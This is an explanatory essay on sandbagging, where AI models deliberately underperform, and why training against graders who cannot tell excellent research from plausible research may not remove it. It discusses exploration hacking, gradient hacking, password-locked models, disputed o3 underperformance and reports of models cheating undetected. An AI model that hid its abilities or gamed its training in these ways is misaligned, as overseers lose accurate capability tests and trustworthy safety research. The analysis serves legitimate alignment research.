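# Why training against weak graders may fail to remove deliberate underperformance on research tasks

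## Deliberate underperformance and how graded training normally corrects it

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means intentionally doing a task worse than one could. In games and sport, a strong player might sandbag to get an easier match or a better handicap. AI researchers use the word for a trained system, usually a large language model, that holds back an ability its developers want to use or measure.

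Developers usually correct bad work by grading what a system produces and training it to produce more of what earned high grades. When the grades are reliable, a system that deliberately underperforms scores lower, so training should remove the habit. This method is less reliable for research, because the grader (the person, model or procedure whose score serves as the training reward) often cannot tell excellent research from plausible but mediocre research. A system that submits mediocre work may then score as well as it would have with its best work.

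The question matters in practice because developers want AI systems to do this sort of work. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, by Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research (May 2025), lists the areas where underperformance would hurt most: research on AI safety and security; tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score can spare a system from closer scrutiny; the monitoring of one model by another; and the production of grades and example answers for training further models. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb...* covers a study by people from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic that starts from the same worry. Future systems may evaluate research ideas, write complex software and contribute to safety research, and people will struggle to verify the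 quality of that work. The study targets work that looks adequate but is intentionally subpar.

### What counts as holding back

A poor result alone is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. The system may be unable to do better, whatever its motives. Or it may be careless, and skip a check or stop early even though poor work serves no aim it has.

Reward hacking is easy to confuse with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It means earning a high grade in a way the grader did not intend, for instance by writing a program that recognises the tests it has to pass and prints the expected answers. A reward hacker tries to get a high grade, while a sandbagger avoids good work even when good work would earn a higher grade. Under a weak grader, which often cannot tell which of two outputs is better, both may submit the same polished but empty report, so they can't be told apart from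 the report alone. A better grader would help to distinguish them, because a reward hacker should start doing real work as soon as only real work scores well, whereas a sandbagger will change only as fast as training changes it.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure intention in a language model, but a workable test for deliberate underperformance is to check what the drop in performance depends on. Suppose a model scores low when its instructions include a warning that a high score will lead to retraining, and scores high without that warning. The drop then depends on a consequence of doing well, which neither inability nor carelessness explains.

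Stastny and Shlegeris distinguish two kinds of sandbagging. In the first, a system hides a latent capability, which is an ability it has but does not show on the task at hand. For example, it can spot the backdoor in a piece of code but reports nothing. In the second, a system fails to live up to its potential by avoiding learning a skill that training would otherwise have given it. The system also cannot use a skill it never learned against its developers. Stastny and Shlegeris place dangerous-capability tests and monitoring under the first kind, and safety research under the second.

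They are not very worried about systems that decline to learn. A system that does not yet know what good work looks like will have trouble avoiding it, and training will reinforce any good work it stumbles on. This argument assumes that the grader notices the good work. It also leaves out a possibility that matters a great deal for research: the system may have already learned the skill elsewhere.

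Sandbagging is an unusual worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its developers' goals. Most such worries assume that training works, in that it produces systems that do well by the developers' own measurements. A system may do too well by a flawed measure, or it may do well while it waits for a chance to act on other goals (researchers call this scheming). As Stastny and Shlegeris point out, anyone who fears that a misaligned system will do *badly* has to explain why training did not work.

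### How training on grades works

A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a prompt, and each run samples one of them. In reinforcement learning from grades, the model makes a batch of attempts at a task, and a grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine the probability of each answer. Attempts that scored above the batch average become more likely, and those that scored below it become less likely. This process repeats with the adjusted model. The simplest variant, expert iteration, trains the model to imitate its own best-scoring attempt.

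A small calculation shows where the pressure on a sandbagger comes from. Suppose that on some type of task the system either makes a full effort, with probability p, or holds back, with probability 1 − p. Write G_full and G_held for the average grades that the two behaviours earn. The average grade over many attempts is

J = p · G_full + (1 − p) · G_held.

Training acts on p through an internal number z, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so that raising z makes a full effort more likely. The slope of the average grade with respect to z is

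dJ/dz = p (1 − p) (G_full − G_held),

and each update moves z by a step in proportion to that slope.

Programming is an example of a checkable task, one whose result a grader can judge reliably once it exists. Suppose hidden tests decide the grade, full-effort code passes 90% of the time, and code written while holding back passes 30% of the time. If the system starts out making a full effort on one task in ten, about 45 updates with a step size of 1 raise that to nine in ten. These numbers are invented, and a real model has billions of weights where the sketch has a single z. But those details don't change the direction of the push, which depends on the gap between the two grades. As long as full effort earns the higher grade, every update makes holding back a little rarer.

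The formula does not include true quality, meaning how good the work would prove to be if people knew everything relevant about it. This hardly matters on a checkable task, where the grade and true quality rise and fall together. The formula also includes the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero when the system almost never makes a full effort. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the system tries, and a system that withholds its good behaviour during training to keep it from being reinforced is exploration hacking.

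Underperforming consistently is hard because a system that is unsure which answers score well may give a good one by mistake. Where good and bad answers lie close together, trainers can inject randomness to make such mistakes more common. On a checkable task, each mistake earns a high grade, so training reinforces it. Stastny and Shlegeris cite suggestive evidence that training can exploit these mistakes. It comes from experiments on password-locked models, which researchers train to perform well only when the prompt contains a certain password.

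### The hypothesis about checkable tasks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated the optimistic expectation precisely in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023). Under this hypothesis, if a model is capable of a task and not wildly superhuman, and people can check whether it has done the task, then, with rare exceptions, they can get it to do the task using existing training techniques.

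Carlsmith takes his illustration from the researcher Carl Shulman. A blue banana will appear on a computer's screen only if someone hacks the computer, which you do not know how to do. A model can hack it but would rather do anything else. Under the hypothesis, you can probably still train the model to put the banana on the screen. Carlsmith uses "sandbagging" a little more loosely than the definition above, since he also counts a model that does not know it has the ability.

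The argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training does not have to create it, and the check supplies a signal that can draw it out. Carlsmith quotes an exchange in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks Shulman about a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who had to deliver real results to keep his job and could still pass secrets to the other side. Shulman replies that the comparison fails because the spy cooperated to serve motives he already had. Nobody rewired his brain a little each time he happened to help the project, which is roughly what training does to a model.

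If this is right, a developer who can grade performance on a dangerous skill can use training to find out whether a model has that skill, because the model cannot keep hiding it under training. Developers could also get useful work out of systems they do not trust, such as finding security holes or reporting checkable evidence of misalignment. Carlsmith adds that the checker can be a large team that spends heavily and uses its own AI assistance. Models' work on tasks that people can check unaided may help people check harder tasks, and work on those may help with harder ones still.

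The main objection concerns tasks that only the model knows how to do. If the model produces only failed attempts at the hack, the trainers can see that the attempts failed, but they have no success to reward and do not know what one would involve. Carlsmith therefore also states a weaker hypothesis, about tasks that people can already perform. For these tasks, the trainers can write demonstrations for the model to imitate. People can perform fewer tasks than they can check, so the weaker hypothesis covers less, but it is easier to believe.

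Carlsmith credits conversations with other researchers for the point that a model risks corrective training if it holds back on a task people turn out to know how to do, and that this training might alter the motives it was protecting. A cautious sandbagger would therefore hold back only where it was confident that people didn't know how to do the task. It would also have to consider what other AI systems might reveal, if developers kept those systems from coordinating. This could well deter sandbagging on many checkable tasks. But as Carlsmith says, the deterrent would then come from the model's uncertainty, not from the training signal by itself. That is less comfortable to rely on, because predicting where the deterrent fails requires guessing how the model itself weighs the risks and benefits.

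Carlsmith allows for exceptions and does not claim to know how many there are. A commenter on the "no sandbagging" post gave the example of asking a model for the slogan of the AI rebellion, a secret phrase that would set off bad behaviour in any copy of the model that read it. Trainers could check an answer by feeding it to another copy and watching what it does. But the model could easily withhold the phrase by giving it a negligible probability, since no trainer could guess it. The commenter had no idea whether such a slogan is realistic and was unsure whether to call the case sandbagging. Carlsmith suspects that introspective tasks, such as reporting the circumstances in which one would try to seize power, are also exceptions, because people are unlikely to know the answers already. He also mentions gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it. Models that can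 do that might sandbag even on tasks that people can perform.

The exceptions harm testing more than they harm useful work. A developer who cannot tell in advance which tasks are exceptions cannot treat a failure as proof that the model is unable to do the task, though a success still shows that it can. Evan Hubinger, whose discussion of the limits of reinforcement learning Carlsmith cites, draws a related distinction in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He had earlier written that behavioural tests would likely be fine for measuring capabilities, but that testing whether a model is aligned probably requires some understanding of its inner workings.

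Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but even if it holds without exception, much research falls outside it. A computer can check a formal proof, and timing a new algorithm shows whether it runs faster. But judging whether a research agenda is promising, or whether a proposed safety method will still work on more capable systems, is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and people's judgement of it may be systematically wrong. Carlsmith himself gives safety research as an example of what his hypothesis doesn't cover. Suppose that a misaligned model could generate excellent ideas for making AI systems safe, but nobody can check which ideas will work. Developers can train it to produce ideas that look good to them, which is different from training it to produce ideas that work.

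### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that training may leave sandbagging in place on research tasks runs as follows.

1. The system can do excellent research in the area at issue.
2. It has a disposition not to, and hands in plausible, mediocre work where it could have done better.
3. The grader scores that mediocre work about as high as excellent work.
4. Grades are few, because research projects take long and cost a lot to judge.
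5. Therefore training on those grades exerts little pressure on the system to stop holding back.

A reader replying to Stastny and Shlegeris's post made a very similar point, expecting sandbagging to be even more of a problem if developers cannot reliably recognise good performance, if training needs many examples to change the behaviour, or if there are few examples to train on. Models would not need to exploration hack in these cases, which the reader thought included a lot of important tasks. The reader added that this is a real problem only if the models already have the relevant capabilities in latent form, generalised from tasks on which developers could train them well.

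In the training-loop calculation, a weak grader shrinks the gap between G_full and G_held. If the gap is exactly zero, the slope is zero and more grades don't help. If the grader slightly prefers the better work, the number of grades starts to matter. With the average grades 0.02 apart instead of the 0.6 in the programming example, and everything else the same, going from full effort on one attempt in ten to nine in ten takes about 1,300 updates instead of 45. A developer with endless gradable projects could wait for that, but one with a few dozen could not. Weak grading and scarce grades therefore reinforce each other, and the argument doesn't need either to be extreme.

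A system can deliberately underperform at research only if it is able to do better. If grades on research are as uninformative as the argument supposes, they cannot have taught the system to do excellent research. It must have learned that skill from other sources, such as mathematics and programming, experiments with clear outcomes, or the human writing that models first learn to predict. Without such a source, the system would be a mediocre researcher with no ability to hide, and its developers would face an ordinary shortfall in capability.

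Training on checkable tasks rewards effort as well as skill. The conclusion matters only if the skill carries over to research and the effort does not, which is the argument's most fragile assumption. A system might learn that effort is rewarded where tests exist, and treat a vague request for a research proposal differently. But how far effort transfers from checkable to fuzzy tasks is an empirical question.

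The premise about disposition is conditional, and the argument includes no explanation of why a system would come to hold back. The motive Stastny and Shlegeris offer is that a misaligned system has an incentive to do poor safety research because good safety research would threaten its ability to pursue its own goals. Whether any training process produces systems with such goals is a separate dispute that the five steps do not address.

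The conclusion is also modest, since little pressure is still some pressure, and even slow correction may be good enough in a low-stakes setting, where no single project matters much. The argument also doesn't cover everything developers could do besides grading research. Stastny and Shlegeris consider a range of other measures and say they are highly uncertain about the overall difficulty. They expect that developers will easily train sandbagging away in some domains, but see little hope in others. They judge the risk substantially lower if developers apply the countermeasures with care.

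### Whether current models hold back

The premise about disposition has the least support in present-day systems. It helps to distinguish how ordinary models behave in normal use from how models behave after researchers have trained or prompted them to underperform.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that ordinary models often seem to "try" to make their output look good while doing something sloppy or incomplete. This happens mostly on larger and harder tasks, tasks other than straightforward software engineering, and tasks that a program cannot easily check. When he gives models very difficult problems in long automated runs, they quite commonly cheat without making it clear that they did. Later runs on the same project often fail to flag the cheating too, partly, he thinks, because the write-up convinces the model that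 reads it.

This is one experienced user's account rather than a measurement, but it is directly relevant because the bad work it describes occurs where grading is weak. It does not establish that the model is hiding ability. Training that rewarded the appearance of good work would produce the same pattern in a model with nothing to hide, and by the definitions above, that model would be reward hacking or careless. To claim deliberate underperformance, we would also want evidence that the model could have done the task properly and chose not to.

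In the replies to the LessWrong copy of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a laboratory employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" praised the post and disagreed more with its mood than with its particular claims. One disputed point was whether current models "training-game", meaning that they actively model the training process and choose actions that will score well in it. A model that does not reason about its training in this way is unlikely to underperform strategically, even if its work is poor.

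Experiments in which researchers install the behaviour give much cleaner results. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), researchers used synthetic data to train two small models, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, to hide knowledge unless given a password. The models then also hid what they knew on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that was not used in that training. Models could also aim for a specific score, which is less conspicuous than a sudden collapse. The researchers also fine-tuned a large model, Llama 3 70b, to imitate the much weaker Llama 2 7b whenever the password was missing. These results show that language models can underperform selectively and believably, and that a low test score is weak evidence of low ability. They don't measure how often a model would underperform unasked, because the researchers induced the behaviour. The models are also old and small by the standards of 2026,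 so the results are better read as a lower bound on what a capable system could manage.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is harder to classify. It underperformed in researchers' tests, and people who have studied the cases disagree about why. Some think it wanted to avoid the consequences of a high score for its own deployment. Others think it believed the user wanted a low score and tried to oblige, or that the test merely confused it. Investigators who think it was trying to oblige note that two unrelated changes to the test made the underperformance disappear entirely, though neither explicitly told the model to do well. Other participants urged caution about attributing the underperformance to either misalignment or confusion. If a model holds back to please its user, it should stop once the user makes clear that good work is welcome, but a model with its own stake in the outcome has no such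 reason to stop.

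## What training rewards when the grader cannot tell excellent work from plausible work

Training changes a model's behaviour only through the grades, whether the model holds back to please its user or to serve its own aims. A small numerical example shows what happens when two outputs of very different value get the same grade.

### Three reports and one grader

Suppose a system can answer a research question with one of three kinds of report.

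| Report | True quality | Starting probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 0.01 | 7 |
| Plausible but mediocre | 4 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Bad | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |

The numbers are invented. The system can write the excellent report, since it does so one time in a hundred. The grader easily identifies bad reports but cannot tell the other two kinds apart. Before training, the average true quality is 0.01 × 10 + 0.59 × 4 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.86, and the average grade is 5.

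Developers usually subtract a penalty from the grade that grows as the trained model moves away from the starting model. This keeps the model's language sensible and makes it less likely to drift into strange outputs that happen to fool the grader. Write p₀(x) for the starting probability of an output x, p(x) for its probability after training, and G(x) for its grade. The trainer looks for the probabilities that maximise

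Σ p(x) · G(x) − b · Σ p(x) · ln[p(x) / p₀(x)].

The first sum is the average grade. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it changes. The number b sets the strength of the penalty for changing.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. This means that G(x) − b · ln[p(x) / p₀(x)] must have the same value for every output, and solving for p(x) gives

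p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(G(x) / b).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows more generally that if the starting model gives every output some probability, this objective has exactly one optimum, where every output still has some probability.

Dividing the formula for the excellent report by the one for the mediocre report gives the odds between them:

p(exc) / p(med) = [p₀(exc) / p₀(med)] · exp([G(exc) − G(med)] / b).

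When the grades are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at their initial 1 to 59. With b = 0.1, practically no bad reports remain, and 1 in 60 of the remaining reports is excellent. The average true quality is then about 4.1.

Training has raised quality above 2.86 and the average grade from 5 to 7, but almost all of the gain comes from replacing bad reports with mediocre ones. The system still mostly produces work of quality 4 when it could produce work of quality 10. Lowering b doesn't help, because the odds no longer depend on it.

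The result also does not depend on this exact penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a variant that reverses the direction of the divergence. The optimum is then proportional to p₀(x) / (λ − G(x)), where λ is a constant slightly above the top grade, so two outputs with the same grade again keep their starting odds.

### Without the penalty, the commoner report pulls ahead

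The plain policy gradient drops the penalty and only increases the average grade. When excellent and merely plausible work get the same grade, this method lowers the odds of excellent work, whereas training with the penalty leaves them unchanged.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reason for a system that holds one adjustable score per output and turns the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the odds between outputs i and j changes at the rate

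p(i) · a(i) − p(j) · a(j),

where a is an output's grade minus the current average grade. The excellent and mediocre reports have the same a, which is positive for as long as bad reports drag the average down. But the mediocre report starts with 59 times the probability, so it gets 59 times the push. The system samples it more often, and each sample reinforces it.

By this equation, the odds against excellence in the example grow from 59 to 1 to about 470 to 1 when bad reports have fallen to 1% of the output, and to about 1,500 to 1 when they reach 0.1%. The share of excellent reports falls from 1% to about 0.2% by the time bad reports are down to 1%, and it keeps shrinking, even though every excellent report earned the top grade.

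*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same winner-take-all behaviour in a model of GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use to train reasoning models and that scores each attempt against others at the same prompt. When the grader can separate good answers from bad ones, the bad answers die out, and the good answer that was most likely at the start takes over. Our grader counts both the excellent and the mediocre report as good, so the mediocre one takes over because it started out more likely.

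Both analyses treat a language model as choosing among a few fixed options, and the size of the effect depends on the update rule. The plain policy gradient does worse than the penalised optimum in this example, but that extra damage doesn't occur with every reinforcement learning method. The natural gradient, for instance, would keep the odds at 59 to 1. More generally, when the grader scores two reports equally, the reward doesn't push training towards the better one.

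Sinha and colleagues propose to remedy this by dividing each reward by the current probability of the output that earned it, so that common outputs lose their advantage. The procedure settles when each output's probability is proportional to its grade. In the example, excellent reports then make up 7/16 of the output, or 44%, and average quality rises to 6.25. One report in eight is still bad, which is a real drawback, but the average is much better than 4.1.

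However, the trainer has to count how often each kind of output occurs. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on positions in a grid, sets of hypotheses and molecules, where a program can tell whether two outputs are the same. Research reports almost never repeat word for word, so a trainer would need to sort them into kinds. Sorting them by quality requires the distinction that the grader cannot make, and sorting by wording wouldn't help much, since a system may have many ways to phrase the same mediocre report.

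In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) worry that a misaligned system could choose among equally rewarded solutions to serve its own purposes, and they want training to make that choice random. A bonus for randomness would do this in theory, but in practice a model can raise its randomness in trivial ways, such as by varying variable names in its code. They propose a game between two models instead, though commenters doubted that it would push bad outputs much below half of the total.

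### Near-ties

Exact ties are rare, so it is more useful to consider a grader that gives the two kinds of work slightly different grades. The table below keeps b at 0.1 and varies only the gap between the two grades.

| Excellent report's grade minus mediocre report's grade | Excellent reports after training | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| +0.2 | 11% | 4.7 |
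| +0.41 | about 50% | 7.0 |
| +0.5 | 72% | 8.3 |
| +1 | 99.7% | 10.0 |

In the top row, the grader gives the mediocre report half a point extra for polish, and the odds against excellence become 59 · e⁵, or about 8,800 to 1. If the half point goes to the excellent report instead, its share rises to about 72%. An advantage of b · ln 59, or about 0.41 points, is enough to overcome the starting odds of 59 to 1 and make excellent reports as common as mediocre ones. That is a small difference for a grader whose marks run from 2 to 7.

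Only the ratio of the edge to b matters. An edge of 0.05 points at b = 0.01 has the same effect as an edge of 0.5 points at b = 0.1. So training can, in principle, correct a system that holds back even if the grader is not good at judging research, provided that the better report scores slightly higher on average, the trainer penalizes change only lightly, and there are enough grades to reveal the difference. If the average scores are exactly tied, training has no difference to magnify. If the grader mistakenly favors the worse report, training magnifies that preference just as strongly, as the top row shows.

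Whether reports tie can depend on how the developer asks for grades. Two reports that each earn a 7 when read alone may not look equal side by side. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* made this point about an AI that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but never mentions what the team has overlooked. An answer that mentions the omission would beat one that doesn't, if the judges can recognise the issue once they see it. If they can't, they would be choosing at random, and the answers would again be tied.

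Pfau and Irving distinguished this example from sandbagging because the AI still earns a high reward. The commenter considered it sandbagging, and seems right, because a high grade from a judge who missed the omission doesn't make the advice any better. The disagreement shows how easily a definition that refers only to reward would exclude the cases that weak graders miss.

### Random error and systematic error

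*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of grading error. Random errors are equally likely for all answers of the same true merit, whatever the question. Systematic errors depend on the particular question or answer. For example, a grader might pass any answer that contains a certain word, or any answer close to the right one. A system can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

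Suppose our grader would give the excellent report 7.5 and the mediocre one 7, but random error shifts each grade by up to three points in either direction. A mediocre report will then often outscore an excellent one. Over many reports, though, the errors cancel and the averages settle at 7.5 and 7. The uncertainty in an average of n independent grades shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Training follows the average difference, so this kind of random error means that training requires more grades and time, but it doesn't change the direction of training.

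Half a point for polish behaves differently because the grader adds it every time. A thousand more grades only measure the mistake more precisely.

For a pass/fail grader, let J (Youden's index) be the probability that it passes an excellent report minus the probability that it passes a mediocre one. If a pass is worth one point and a fail zero, J is the difference between the average grades of the two kinds of report. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training drives out the worse work when J is above zero, teaches nothing when J is zero, and makes the worse work take over when J is below zero. They tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python code while deliberately corrupting the test results, and saw the switch from learning to unlearning at J = 0, as predicted.

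They summarise the result for positive J as "rate, not fate". Without a penalty, grader error changes how fast the system learns but not where it ends up. With a penalty, random errors also change the endpoint, because they shrink the gap while b stays the same. With the same starting odds of 59 to 1, b = 0.1 and one point for a pass, a perfect grader would bring excellent reports to 99.7% of the reports that are not bad. A grader that gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of reports has J = 0.4 and would bring them only to about 48%. A trainer who knew the error rate could lower b to compensate.

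*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and reaches a compatible conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for change. Models vary a lot in how much error they tolerate. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4). The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect reasonably well, but it can't guarantee how any particular model will respond.

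Experiments by Egashira and colleagues show that systematic errors can matter much more than random ones. They trained small models on sums with decimals and introduced controlled errors into a perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in one common format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format and then kept improving.

When the checker accepted near-misses, nearly every answer earned full reward by about step 50, so the grades no longer distinguished one attempt from another. With no reward for further improvement, accuracy stalled below the level that clean training reached. Of the cases tested, this one is the closest to weakly graded research, with a nearly correct sum corresponding to a plausible report. The models stalled even though the experiment involved no hidden motive.

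The worst case was a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python". Models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. One pattern of error could cause collapse even when it was rare at first, while another caused only a plateau despite a higher error rate.

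Adding more graders reduces random error but does much less to reduce errors the graders share. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. If all nine give extra credit for polish, averaging their scores won't remove that bias.

### The same grades from an honest system and an underperforming one

Two hypothetical systems have identical abilities. One holds back and starts with the probabilities used so far: 0.01 for an excellent report, 0.59 for a mediocre one and 0.40 for a bad one. The other makes an honest effort and starts with 0.59 for excellent, 0.01 for mediocre and 0.40 for bad, and its bad reports are honest failures. Both face the original grader, which gives excellent and mediocre reports 7 and bad reports 2.

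After training with the penalty, the honest system writes an excellent report 59 times in 60, and the average true quality of its reports is 9.9. The other system's average is 4.1. Both systems' expected grades rise from 5 to 7 and match at every step, so a developer could not tell the systems apart from their training curves. Under the plain policy gradient, each system would move further towards the report it already preferred.

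Training removes bad work from both the honest system and the underperforming one. But when the grader gives an excellent report and a merely plausible one the same score, the honest system can keep submitting the excellent report and the underperforming system the plausible one, and neither loses any reward.

Weak grading can also lower the quality of an honest system's work if good work takes more computation. Suppose the excellent report takes longer to write and the developer deducts half a point for the extra computation. With b = 0.1, the honest system's share of excellent reports falls from 98% to about 28%. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a general version of this argument. They use a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure, and prove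 that an optimised AI system with limited effort will tend to put too little of it into qualities its evaluation leaves out.

Wang and Huang call the result inevitable, but it rests on the assumption that the system acts at least partly to earn good grades, rather than to pursue an aim it shares with its developers. The less grades influence its behaviour, the smaller the distortion. Their account also describes carelessness or reward hacking, in which a system saves effort where nobody is looking. A deliberate underperformer would choose the mediocre report even if the excellent one took no extra effort.

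Developers need a measure of how much damage such a system could do while still scoring well. Call any assignment of probabilities to outputs a policy. Let V(p) be a policy's average true quality, Ḡ(p) its average grade, and G* the best average grade that any policy can earn. For a small margin ε, define

Q(ε) = the lowest V(p) among policies with Ḡ(p) ≥ G* − ε.

*Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) builds a game around the lowest true quality that remains possible once training has brought the grade close to its maximum. Developers choose a grader that makes this quality as high as possible, and a misaligned system tries to make it low.

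In our example Q(0) is 4, because a system can earn the maximum grade of 7 by writing only mediocre reports. A margin of half a point lowers Q to 3.7, since the system can then include some bad reports. If the grader instead gives the excellent report 7.5, Q(0) rises to 10, because only a system that always writes excellent reports earns the top grade. But Q falls by 1.2 for every 0.1 of margin, so it is back to 4 at a margin of 0.5. A small grading advantage for excellent reports therefore protects developers only if training leaves the system's grade short of the maximum by less than that advantage.

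Q(ε) is a worst-case measure because it takes the minimum over policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects to the worst-case measures in some earlier papers because they describe a knowledgeable and malicious agent, while the usual fear is of an AI that does harm as a by-product of some unrelated goal. This objection has less force here because a system that deliberately does poor research is trying to do badly on the task at hand, within the limits set by the grade. Even so, a real system might hold back only on certain topics, or only a little, so Q(ε) is better read as a bound than as a forecast.

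The definition also assumes that training gets the grade close to its maximum, which exploration hacking could prevent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state the same assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their bound on bad outputs holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training and human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between grade and quality can be wide on real research tasks. Terekhov and colleagues found that poor proposals for machine-learning experiments could get near-top scores from a weaker grader. They also found that better grading instructions largely closed the gap, but finding those instructions required help from a stronger grader.

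### How ties relate to Goodhart's law

Most theory about imperfect rewards starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where optimising an imperfect reward harder first raises true performance and then lowers it. They found this drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments such as grids and branching trees.

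Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided shape, and training moves the point in the direction that raises the imperfect reward fastest. At first this usually raises the true reward too. When the point reaches the shape's boundary, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They derive a rule for stopping training before that can happen, given a limit on how far the two rewards may diverge. The rule prevented the drop in all their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

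A tie can leave a system underperforming without any such drop. In the worked example, true quality rises from 2.86 to 4.1 and stays there. Even when the grader gives the mediocre report half a point for polish, average quality peaks at about 4.05 as b falls and then drops only to 4.00. Stopping at the peak would recover 0.05 points, while the excellent report is worth six points more than the mediocre one. The 19.3% figure therefore doesn't show how often deliberate underperformance would survive training, and a training run with no sign of Goodhart's law can still leave most of a system's ability unused.

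*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes reward misspecification from reward hacking. A reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs, as when it gives equal grades to work of unequal quality. Reward hacking, as Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in 2022, also requires that pursuing the imperfect reward lowers true performance.

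*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of Skalse's theorems, and our three reports illustrate both. If a system can choose from only a finite set of policies, some imperfect but informative reward is safe from hacking under mild conditions. Suppose the system must pick one kind of report and always write that kind. Switching to another kind then never raises the grade while lowering true quality, so the grader is safe in this sense.

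Under the other theorem, which applies when the system can vary its probabilities freely, an informative reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Suppose a system that writes 90% excellent and 10% bad reports switches to writing only mediocre ones. Its average grade rises from 6.5 to 7, while its true quality falls from 9.1 to 4.

In the safe case, however, always writing the mediocre report still earns the top grade, so training gives a system that starts out doing this no incentive to change. Being safe from hacking means that pursuing the grade won't make things worse, but it doesn't guarantee that pursuing the grade will bring out the best work.

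*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimisation tends to stay useful when exceptional quality is more common than exceptional grading error. As large errors become relatively more common, a higher grade first stops indicating better work and may eventually indicate worse work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines these three regimes. When excellent and merely plausible reports tie for the top grade, the situation resembles the middle regime, because the grade carries no information about quality among those reports. However, these results concern the average quality of high-scoring outputs, and a deliberate underperformer would not produce a representative sample of them.

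The usual remedies for an imperfect reward are also awkward when the aim is to remove underperformance, because they involve optimising less strongly, for example by stopping training early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related case for limiting capability. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward brings about catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, while a suitably constrained agent can improve on the present.

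Gentler training can leave more of the habit in place in a system that holds back. Raising b from 0.1 to 1 makes training gentler and increases the break-even edge from 0.41 points to 4.1. If the grader favours excellent reports by half a point, they then make up under 3% of the output instead of 72%. If it favours polished reports by the same amount, gentler training is the better choice, because the odds against excellence end near 97 to 1 instead of 8,800 to 1. A developer deciding how hard to train therefore needs to know which kind of report the grader favours, and cannot learn this from the grades alone.

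## How well people and models grade research

Developers can find out which kind of work a grader favours by testing the grader separately. They can give the same work to two independent graders, whose disagreements reveal random error but not the mistakes that both make. To find systematic error, they can compare grades with something closer to true quality, such as how a project turned out. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on machine-learning papers.

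### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

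Many of these disagreements were mild. When the people who oversaw the 2021 reviews saw what the other committee wrote, 48% of their responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

The usefulness of grades for training depends on how much more likely a good paper is to be accepted than a weaker one. The papers' true quality is unknown, but one committee's decisions can serve as a rough substitute when judging the other's. In 2021, one committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other accepted, but only 15% of those that the other rejected. With enough grades, training could make good use of this difference, as long as the judgement that the committees share reflects true quality.

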